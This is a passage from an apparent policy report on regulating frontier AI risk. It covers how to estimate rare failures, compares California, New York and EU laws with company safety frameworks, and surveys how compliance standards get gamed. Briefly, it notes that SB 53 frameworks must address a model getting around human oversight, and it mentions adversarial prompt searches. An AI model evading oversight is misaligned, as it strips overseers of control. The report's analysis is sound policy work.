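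That is a good answer for aviation, but it relies on conditions that frontier AI does not yet meet. Aircraft designers build on earlier designs with long service records. They must also ensure that no single failure, however unlikely, can be catastrophic. The guidance excludes sabotage from its definition of external events and says it is not feasible to put a number on crew or maintenance errors. For AI, deliberate misuse and human error are among the main dangers.

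British nuclear guidance from 1991, which Littlewood and Strigini also describe, was more cautious. Engineers calculating a plant's safety could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 times when called upon. Any further protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms. A tester can confirm roughly that failure rate with 30,000 clean trials. An AI regulator could similarly cap the reliability that a developer may claim for any one safeguard, but the developer would still have to show that its safeguards do not fail together.

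Other industries have also acknowledged the difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

An ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved. To get more information from each test, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query will produce the unwanted behaviour. A model would almost certainly pass an ordinary test on a query with a one in a million chance, but researchers can use such probabilities to estimate how much higher the probability will be for the worst query in a larger set.

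The highest elicitation probability rises as the number of queries grows, and the forecast extends that trend. In a simplified example, the worst of 1,000 queries has a one in a million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 10,000 has a one in 100,000 chance. If each tenfold increase in queries keeps raising the chance tenfold, a developer who has tested only 10,000 queries can forecast that the worst of ten million will have a one in 100 chance.

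The method assumes that the trend continues and that the test queries resemble the ones people will send. It would miss a failure that arises in a different way, such as through a new technique for getting round the safeguards. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests checking how well the statistical curve fits each case, testing whether the queries capture the extremes, and adding estimates of uncertainty. It also proposes updating the forecasts with live data after release, which would make the sample more realistic but would come too late to justify the release.

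Butler and Finelli's warning about extrapolation also applies here, because a forecasting method that works in the range where researchers can check it may fail far beyond that range. In one of their examples, engineers could test a system for 100 years without seeing two versions fail together, conclude that the versions fail independently, and estimate the failure rate at three in ten billion per hour, when the true rate could be about one in ten million.

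Developers can also search for bad behaviour by optimising prompts to cause it. This is a much better way to find failures than random sampling, but it does not measure how often they would happen in ordinary use. If a search finds nothing, it may also just have been a poor search.

### Scenario models and expert estimates

Testing a model's answers doesn't measure what people do with them. Risk modellers try to fill this gap by setting out the steps between an AI system's abilities and a harm, and estimating how likely each step is or how much damage it would do. Nuclear engineers have long done something similar, tracing possible accidents back to their causes and equipment failures forward to their consequences.

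Ziosi and colleagues describe several 2025 versions of this method for AI. In one, Murray and colleagues select representative scenarios, break each into a sequence of events, and estimate what would happen without AI. They then use benchmark results and other indicators to estimate how AI changes each step, and combine the estimates into an overall figure. Researchers have applied this version to nine models of cybersecurity risk.

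To see how such a model works, suppose 200 ransomware groups each launch ten attacks a year on small firms, 5 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The yearly loss is $10 million. If AI doubles the number of attacks and raises the success rate to 8 percent, the loss is $32 million, so AI adds $22 million. But if the success rate with AI could be anywhere from 5 to 12 percent, AI adds between $10 million and $38 million. Uncertainty about the other numbers would widen the range further.

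This kind of model makes its assumptions visible, so a critic can dispute the 8 percent without rejecting the whole calculation. Its main weakness is that it covers only the scenarios that the people who built it thought of. Ziosi and colleagues also note that researchers have not yet worked out how to combine test results, usage data, incident reports and studies of how much AI helps an attacker. A benchmark score is at best an indirect measure of how many real attacks would succeed.

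Where there is little data, the numbers usually have to come from experts. Experts can take account of things that no test measures, such as how many groups want to build a biological weapon and how competent they are. But their estimates reflect what they believe, and are useful only if those beliefs have some basis. Ziosi and colleagues report that the proper use and limits of expert estimates for frontier AI remain underexplored.

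Littlewood and Strigini show how much the estimate would then depend on prior belief. Engineers who want to expect a million hours of safe operation after testing for only 1,000 must essentially believe in the million hours before they start. An AI developer that combines a short test with a confident panel of experts is in the same position. The experienced searchers in the experiment that Judge Peck cited were also badly overconfident, but somebody could check their estimate afterwards by counting the documents. Nobody can check an estimate of a one in ten million chance of catastrophe in this way.

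### Formal guarantees

A mathematical proof could in principle cover every possible input, so it would avoid the need for billions of trials. Engineers can prove that a design has a certain property, such as never granting access without a valid password, or that code matches its specification.

Littlewood and Strigini objected that a proof may contain mistakes, though they expected better techniques to reduce that problem greatly, and proof-checking software has improved a great deal since 1993. Their more basic objection is that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong however good the proof techniques are.

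The hard part of proving a frontier AI system safe is specifying what to prove. A developer might be able to prove that the software around a model never lets it open a network connection, provided the hardware behaves as specified. But to prove that the model never helps anyone build a weapon, the developer would first need a precise definition of "help" that covers every conversation, including harmless-looking questions whose answers someone combines later. Proof is therefore most promising for the barriers around a model, where engineers can specify exactly what must not happen.

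### Capability thresholds as stand-ins

Most frontier developers test whether a model has reached a capability threshold instead of estimating risk directly. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. One example is the ability to guide a novice through a difficult step in making a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues favour this approach for now because abilities are much easier to test than risks.

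They would still use a risk threshold to set the capability threshold. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how an AI system could cause the harm and work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit. In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was.

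The last step can be very difficult because the effect to be measured may be tiny. Suppose society will accept an increase of one in 100,000 in the yearly chance of a biological attack, and ten groups try to carry one out each year. To stay within that limit, the model can raise each group's chance of success by at most about one in a million. No experiment with human volunteers could detect such a small effect, so the developer has to choose a cruder sign of danger and hope it appears early enough.

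The risk from a model depends on its abilities, but also on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared. Two models with the same test score could therefore pose very different risks, for example if one is available to everyone and the other only to a few approved laboratories. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds are poorly suited to harms that do not show up in a model's performance, such as violations of fundamental rights.

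The test may also underestimate the ability if evaluators give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its eventual users will have. A safety margin would help because the developer would act before the model appeared to reach the dangerous level. But Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave one out.

Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer usually argues that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The developer then needs to know how often those safeguards will fail, which again raises the problem of measuring very low failure rates.

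### Are targets useful if nobody can verify them?

Koessler and colleagues think it is worth setting risk thresholds even though current estimates are unreliable. A company that has already built an expensive model has a strong incentive to decide that the model's risk is acceptable, which is harder to do if the company has published a limit in advance. A common unit such as expected deaths also lets a company compare very different dangers, so that it does not spend heavily on a small cyber risk while neglecting a larger biological one. And a threshold leaves the company free to adopt better safeguards as they appear.

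Littlewood and Strigini also defend numerical requirements for software, despite their doubts about verifying them. If a plant's safety calculation assumes that its computer almost never fails, nobody can show that the plant is safe without showing that the assumption holds. Dropping the requirement would hide this problem. They add that a failure probability of one in a billion per hour is less extreme than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

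The main objection, raised by Ziosi and colleagues, is that numerical scores can conceal uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Suppose a developer estimates the yearly risk of a catastrophe at one in 20 million by multiplying four quantities, each of which could be ten times too low. The true risk could then be as high as one in 2,000. A regulator who sees only the estimate will conclude that the system meets a limit of one in ten million.

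A risk threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. They also think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable, because this requires weighing harms to the public against benefits.

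The objection is strong against certifying a risk estimate but weaker against having a target. With a target of one in ten million, a developer can still see that a safeguard that fails once in 400 attacks is nowhere near good enough. The target can also show which assumptions matter most, provided the developer publishes the range of its estimate and the reasons for it. Levy and Perl's proposal to test systems statistically against a maximum failure rate is practical where the limit is around one in 10,000 and the trials reflect real use. If a safeguard passed 30,000 such trials without a failure, its developer could honestly certify that result, but could not certify from it that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten million.

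## Which standard do current AI laws and company policies use?

AI laws in the United States and the European Union mainly set process standards of the management-based kind, like the rules that require American meat plants to write hazard plans. California and New York require a large developer to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The European Union also expects a developer to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, but the developer proposes the test. American law sets no maximum failure rate or probability of catastrophe for frontier AI.

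### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties fall only on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must each publish a "frontier AI framework" describing their approach to ten topics. The topics include capability thresholds, the safeguards applied when a model may cross one, the use of outside evaluators, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight.

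SB 53 does not specify where a threshold should lie or how well a safeguard must work, but it does require developers to comply with their own frameworks. The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, by contrast, let firms write a plan and ignore it.

A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators when it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law requires the developer to disclose test results but sets no pass mark for them, much as judges have treated recall in document searches.

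A large developer breaches SB 53 if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework
- fails to report an incident
- fails to follow its own framework

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company in this group.

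SB 53 does not penalize a developer for causing a catastrophe. It defines catastrophic risk by outcome, as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. But that definition is used to determine what a developer's framework must address and what the developer must report. If a model helped someone kill 100 people with a biological weapon, the developer would owe no penalty under SB 53 as long as it had followed its framework, told the truth and reported the attack on time. Victims might still sue under other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place.

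The rule on false statements resembles the lawyer's certification under Rule 26(g). It exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that honestly but carelessly gives the public a false assurance about a model therefore still breaks the law.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed a broader duty on developers, requiring them to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. A court could have considered whether the developer's whole approach was careful enough, including whether it should have taken precautions it had never promised. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53 mentions "due care" proportional to foreseeable risk only in its introductory findings, which impose no duty.

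SB 53 became weaker as it went through the legislature. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), one version required annual independent audits, starting in 2030, of whether each large developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol. The final law requires no audit. A California Legislature analysis lists other late changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

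New York followed a similar course with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 used a standard based on estimated risk, barring large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that removed the ban on unreasonable risk and replaced most of the act with California's approach.

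The amended act, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The framework it requires covers the same ten topics as California's, but the developer must describe "in detail" how it handles them. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

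New York's law also creates an office to administer it, and large developers fund that office. They must file a disclosure statement with it to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so it is a registration, not a safety licence. The office can write rules and require more reporting, but the act does not mention a power to set a risk limit.

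Neither state requires an outsider to test the model. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that legislators in both states considered requiring outside evaluation but removed the requirement. Developers only have to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. In 2026, Illinois approved a bill, SB 315, that makes outside evaluation mandatory.

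### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. CSIS notes that the EU covers a wider range of harms than the American laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

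The Act describes these duties in a few lines, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the detail. Companies may sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to write a framework and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model explaining why they consider the risk acceptable.

Most of the chapter concerns process. A signatory must look for risks beyond a standard list, model how they could lead to harm, test the model, assign responsibility within the company and keep records. But it must also estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, in numbers or in words. It must define measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on the model's capabilities, and allow a safety margin. It may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

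This last requirement makes the Code more of an outcome standard than SB 53, because a company that has followed every procedure must still stop if it finds the risk too high. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could both follow their frameworks and reach opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models.

The EU has stronger means of checking. The Code normally calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find qualified evaluators. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the limit would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per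 violation in California.

### What the companies have promised

These laws hold developers to their own frameworks, so how strict the laws are depends largely on what developers promise in those frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all organise their frameworks around capability thresholds, and each framework combines procedures with a promised result.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out procedures, including which areas the company tests and what evidence internal reviewers consider. The promised result is that OpenAI will not release a model with a "High" capability, such as giving novices meaningful help to make a biological weapon, until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are good enough, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can overrule that decision.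 OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure. When a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company reviews a safety case before release, and an internal governance body decides whether the risk is acceptable.

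Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed the most. In early versions, Anthropic promised to pause if a model's capabilities advanced faster than the required safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The new version relies more on regular public risk reports, one of which the evaluation group METR has reviewed.

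None of these promised results is defined by a number. "Sufficiently minimise" and "acceptable" describe results, but the company that made the promise decides whether it has achieved them. The company can also change the promise. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change.

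In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined how much safety frameworks commit AI companies to do. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the relevant quotations and their reasoning.

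The scores were low, ranging from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

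The right-hand column is the most relevant to the choice between process and outcome. Governance includes who makes decisions and who audits them, and at least one company had made a fairly strong promise on most of these matters. Risk analysis includes stating how much risk the company will tolerate, and even the best promises in this area, taken together, were weak. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods of risk analysis for frontier AI may still need to be developed. This is consistent with the difficulty of estimating very rare harms. But a company can say how much risk it would accept before it knows how to measure that risk, so the difficulty doesn't excuse the vaguest wording.

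They also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. This weakens laws such as SB 53, which require companies to follow their own frameworks. A company that promised only to consider pausing at a certain threshold could lawfully continue after considering it, whereas continuing would violate a framework that promised a pause. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

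The percentages describe companies' documents and don't measure safety. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it has written down, that they scored whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, and that the scoring involved judgement. Their criteria come from a risk management framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped to develop, and a different benchmark would have produced different scores. The finding about vague wording is more reliable than the ranking because anyone can check it against the texts.

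### Licensed private verifiers

Several proposals would have someone other than the developer decide whether the result is good enough. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes the most ambitious of them. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any that fell short.

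This division of labour would suit a government that knows what outcomes it wants but lacks the expertise to write technical rules. But it works only if the government can measure those outcomes. The government could not do this for rare catastrophes, so it would probably end up judging whether each private regulator had used sensible methods.

Some legislators have proposed encouraging developers to seek certification by giving them legal protection. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given a developer certified by a state-approved private body a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill did not pass that year.

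The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill as introduced would require large developers to follow a published framework that meets federal minimum requirements and to undergo an independent compliance audit every year. The very largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation".

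The auditor would check whether the developer had kept to the rules and its own framework, which is a process question. The verification organisation would have the harder task of assessing whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined as enough to ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could suspend the model but would have to justify the suspension at any hearing about it.

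The benchmark is a standard of estimated risk, and could be a very permissive one. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so a verifier who only compared expected loss with benefits would pass the model, even though its risk of catastrophe is 100,000 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' example. A verifier who gave more weight to catastrophes, or less to the developer's forecast of benefits, could reject the same model. Unless the rules for licensed verifiers settle such questions, whether a model passes will depend largely on which verifier the developer hires.

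The summary lists no protection from lawsuits for a developer that passes verification. It does include a requirement for yearly government reports on whether the verifiers remain independent of the industry that pays them.

| Law or bill | Main standard | Outside check on developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk | Yearly audit |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow own framework | None required |
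| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish and follow own framework | None required |
| EU AI Act and Code | Assess and reduce risk; under the Code, proceed only if acceptable | Evaluators usually expected under the Code; Commission may test |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Follow a framework; for the largest firms, benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Yearly audit; licensed verifier for the largest firms |

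### Will federal law replace the state laws?

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from setting their own requirements for AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bill targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still apply their general laws and regulate how people use AI. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. SB 53, by contrast, protects employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report serious dangers or violations to the authorities.

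State AI laws remained in place as of late November 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

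Senators are working on a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that it would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would revive something like SB 1047's process standard and add an official judgement about the model itself. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

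### Evaluators inside the companies

While legislators debate compulsory checks, the companies have agreed to some outside evaluation. CSIS reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what the METR staff publish, but it can insist on narrow redactions.

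OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These evaluators can see much more than the opposing side in a lawsuit. A METR researcher inside Anthropic can notice a problem that an outsider wouldn't have known to request documents about. This access helps with either standard, because an insider can see whether staff follow the framework and whether the test results support the company's claims. But these evaluators are there because the companies invited them, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners away. Their findings also have no automatic legal effect. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, Anthropic could still release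 it, subject to its own framework and the law.

### Does compulsory planning improve results?

Laws like SB 53 rest on the idea that a company forced to study its own risks will reduce them. The best-known test of that idea is environmental economist Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), which studied pollution-control laws that 14 American states adopted in the 1990s. Like the Massachusetts law, these laws required factories to plan how they would cut toxic chemicals but generally did not set a level they had to reach.

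Bennear tracked about 31,000 manufacturing plants in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants report their releases every year. She compared changes in releases at plants that had to plan with changes at plants that did not, which controls for lasting differences between plants and for national trends that affected all of them. The planning laws were associated with a roughly 30 percent fall in reported releases, and plants under them were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source. The effect seemed to fade after about six years.

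That is an impressive reduction for laws that let factories set their own goals. One plausible explanation is that planning led managers to notice cheap savings they had overlooked, which would also explain why the effect faded once they had made the easy changes. The evidence is limited because the plants reported their own figures, and a total in pounds counts a mild chemical the same as a deadly one. States that passed planning laws may also have put other pressure on polluters at the same time.

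The result gives some support to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which go further by making developers carry out their plans. But a factory usually saves money by using less solvent, whereas an AI developer loses money by delaying a model. The planning laws also targeted daily pollution that each plant could measure, and their success in reducing it is weaker evidence that planning can prevent a rare disaster.

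Researchers will struggle to repeat Bennear's study for AI. She could compare plants covered by the planning laws with thousands that were not, but nearly every frontier AI law will cover the same few developers. California will publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents from 2027 and New York from 2028, but most types of incident count only if someone has been hurt, so there may be few to study. The summaries will also be anonymous and combined, so the public will not be able to tell from them whether developers with better plans had fewer incidents.

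## How can each kind of standard be gamed?

A company can game a process standard by completing the required steps without real effort, and an outcome standard by distorting the measurement. Document search can be gamed in both ways, because the side that searches also chooses the method and measures the result. Guha and colleagues looked for ways to sabotage technology-assisted review (TAR), using an approach from computer security in which engineers attack their own systems to find weaknesses. They found six, most of which can also arise by accident, so a bad search is rarely proof of cheating.

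### Six weak points in a document search

Guha and colleagues use *Qualcomm* as their running example. They imagine that the company had used TAR and wanted it to miss the emails from the Joint Video Team (JVT), the group that wrote the video standard.

The software learns from an initial set of documents that lawyers have labelled. If they labelled messages from other mailing lists irrelevant, the software could learn to reject mailing-list messages, including the JVT emails. Further training does not always correct this, because the software often selects which documents the lawyers label next and may never select one from the neglected group.

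Someone can also alter the documents themselves. An employee who expects a lawsuit could save thousands of draft emails that mention the mailing list alongside trivia, so that the software associates the list with irrelevant material. Spelling mistakes and poor scans can also hide a document, as can a routine software setting. Review software often keeps only the 20,000 or so most common words and treats the rest as unknown, which could remove "JVT" from every email. An opponent would struggle to prove bad faith, since leaving out rare words is often sensible.

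Another weakness appears when a party trains one model to answer several requests. Suppose 100,000 documents concern patent filings and only 21 concern the JVT. The software can miss all 21 and still perform well overall, because they make up only 0.02 percent of the responsive documents. But Grossman and Cormack found in simulations that one common type of review software reached high recall on every part of a mixed topic. Guha and colleagues want tests on more kinds of data before they dismiss the problem.

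A party can also exploit the choice of when to stop. Stopping at 75 percent recall leaves a quarter of the responsive documents behind, and the party can try to make sure the damaging ones are among them. Guha and colleagues ran a small simulation in which they hid the notes of a JVT meeting among 1,329 irrelevant emails and gave simple review software a related email chain as its starting example. The software classified the notes as unresponsive with high confidence until about the 400th round of labelling. A team that stopped earlier would have missed the notes, which were the only responsive document besides the email chain. Other software might have found them sooner.

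The fifth weakness is the use of a single figure for the whole search. In the invented pump case, suppose that 500 of the 10,000 responsive documents concern the faulty part and the rest are routine orders and invoices:

| Topic | Responsive documents | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and invoices | 9,500 | 8,900 | 94% |
| Faulty part | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |

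The manufacturer can truthfully report 90 percent recall, above the 70 to 80 percent in the *Broiler Chicken* protocol, even when the customer gets only a fifth of the documents that could decide the case.

The games company Epic accused Apple of something similar in an antitrust lawsuit. Epic said 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple had produced were versions of one automatically generated email. If Apple counted those, it could report recall above 75 percent after finding only 57 percent of the other responsive documents.

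Finally, companies that face many lawsuits can keep the labelled documents from earlier ones as a private benchmark. They can use it to find where each program fails, for instance on short chat messages, and choose the program whose failures suit them. Their opponents have only public benchmarks. Guha, Henderson and Zambrano point out in *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech* that a common one consists of documents from the collapse of Enron in the early 2000s, which contain nothing like modern social media messages.

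That later chapter also describes how a party could rig the final check by having its lawyer judge the sample by a narrow definition of relevance. In the earlier worked example, honest labels gave an estimated recall of 82 percent. If the lawyer had dismissed 10 of the sample's 15 responsive documents as too marginal, the estimate would have risen to 93 percent.

### Why better measurements may beat full disclosure

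Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse of TAR is possible but preventable. Courts can already punish a party for planting misleading documents or deliberately skewing the training set, just as they punish people who doctor photographs. Sabotage is also hard to complete, because the software may correct itself in later rounds or a witness may reveal what is missing. The other side can also negotiate safeguards in advance, such as using random training sets and removing duplicates.

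They worry more about conduct that may not break any rule. A party that trains one model for several requests, or reports only an overall figure, may be saving money or hiding something, and a judge can rarely tell which. Nobody knows how common this is, so they think it is too early to decide whether courts need new rules.

They seem too confident in deterrence, since they themselves observe that courts rarely punish discovery failures. Broadcom did learn of Qualcomm's emails from a witness, but only in the middle of the trial.

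Guha and colleagues object that making the searching side disclose everything about its method, an obvious remedy, can lead to long negotiations that use up the savings from the software. Parties may then go back to keyword searches or manual review, which they often do not measure at all. Disclosure can also expose confidential documents unrelated to the case. And it lets the other side game the process too, for example by insisting on training examples that make the software select too many documents.

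They would rather have the searching side report recall separately for each request, type of document or cluster of similar documents. In the pump case, this would reveal the 20 percent immediately. Software can form the clusters automatically, so nobody has to know in advance which topic the search covered poorly. If the two sides still disagree after seeing the figures, an independent expert could examine the system in confidence.

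This remedy works well for large groups of documents but requires much more reading for small ones, as Guha and colleagues acknowledge. The 500 documents about the faulty part are 0.05 percent of the manufacturer's million, so a lawyer would have to read about 100,000 randomly sampled documents to find 50 of them.

In their later chapter, Guha and colleagues also consider a list of officially approved search protocols, which courts would presume to be reasonable. The list would cut short many arguments about method, but they expect software vendors to lobby for inclusion and lawyers to look for gaps.

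### Compliance for show

A company that follows an approved list of steps may not care whether they work. Many areas of American law, including environmental, securities and employment law, reduce or remove a company's liability if it had an "effective" internal compliance programme. The federal sentencing guidelines for organisations add that failing to prevent an offence does not by itself make a programme ineffective, a rule much like the one for document search. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* argues that such laws encourage programmes that lower a company's liability without reducing misconduct.

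A court can easily confirm that a company has a code of conduct and trains its staff, but it is much harder to tell, especially years later, whether either changed what people did. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore copy the visible features of a good compliance programme and carry on as before. Managers may do the same if they gain from the misconduct while the company bears most of the losses. Krawiec thinks most managers do want to prevent violations. But even they must pay for the visible features, on top of whatever keeps their staff honest, in case something goes wrong.

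Courts can come to treat the existence of compliance procedures as evidence of compliance. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues) studied federal rulings on employment discrimination from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The act did not define compliance clearly, so employers created anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and special offices. As these became common, judges increasingly took them as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, without asking whether they worked. Judges were especially likely to do this when they had to infer an employer's motive, which nobody can observe directly.

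*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such structures without examining them. The pattern was stronger in rulings by liberal judges, who otherwise tend to favour employees. This does not prove that the structures decided the cases, since a judge who already believes an employer may mention its policies as an extra reason. But the judges' inference from the structures was doubtful. The paper cites research in which diversity training did little for women and minorities, while hiring and promotion goals helped when someone held the organisation to them.

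Some formal structures are more than show. Bennear found lower pollution under laws that required factories only to plan. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book on the subject, treats it as an open question under what conditions symbolic structures might work.

An AI developer's safety framework gives outsiders something to check if it specifies a test, a result that would block a release, and a person with the power to block it, but not if it mainly lists committees and principles. Safety cases can also lack substance. An official review criticised the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft as a paperwork exercise.

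### When the measure becomes the target

A company needs more than the right documents to meet an outcome standard, but it can still game one by improving the measurement instead of the result. This is an example of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A test score is useful as long as it tracks what people care about. Once a good score is worth money, companies look for the cheapest way to raise it, which may do nothing for the original goal.

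Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to game an emissions test. Regulators ran the test in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a standard pattern of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars' software detected the test by monitoring the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls in full during the test and made them less effective on the road, so the cars polluted much more there.

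The laboratory readings were accurate because the cars were that clean during the test, so repeating it would only have produced more good results. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

### Who pays the auditor

A regulator that relies on other people's measurements may also get false readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

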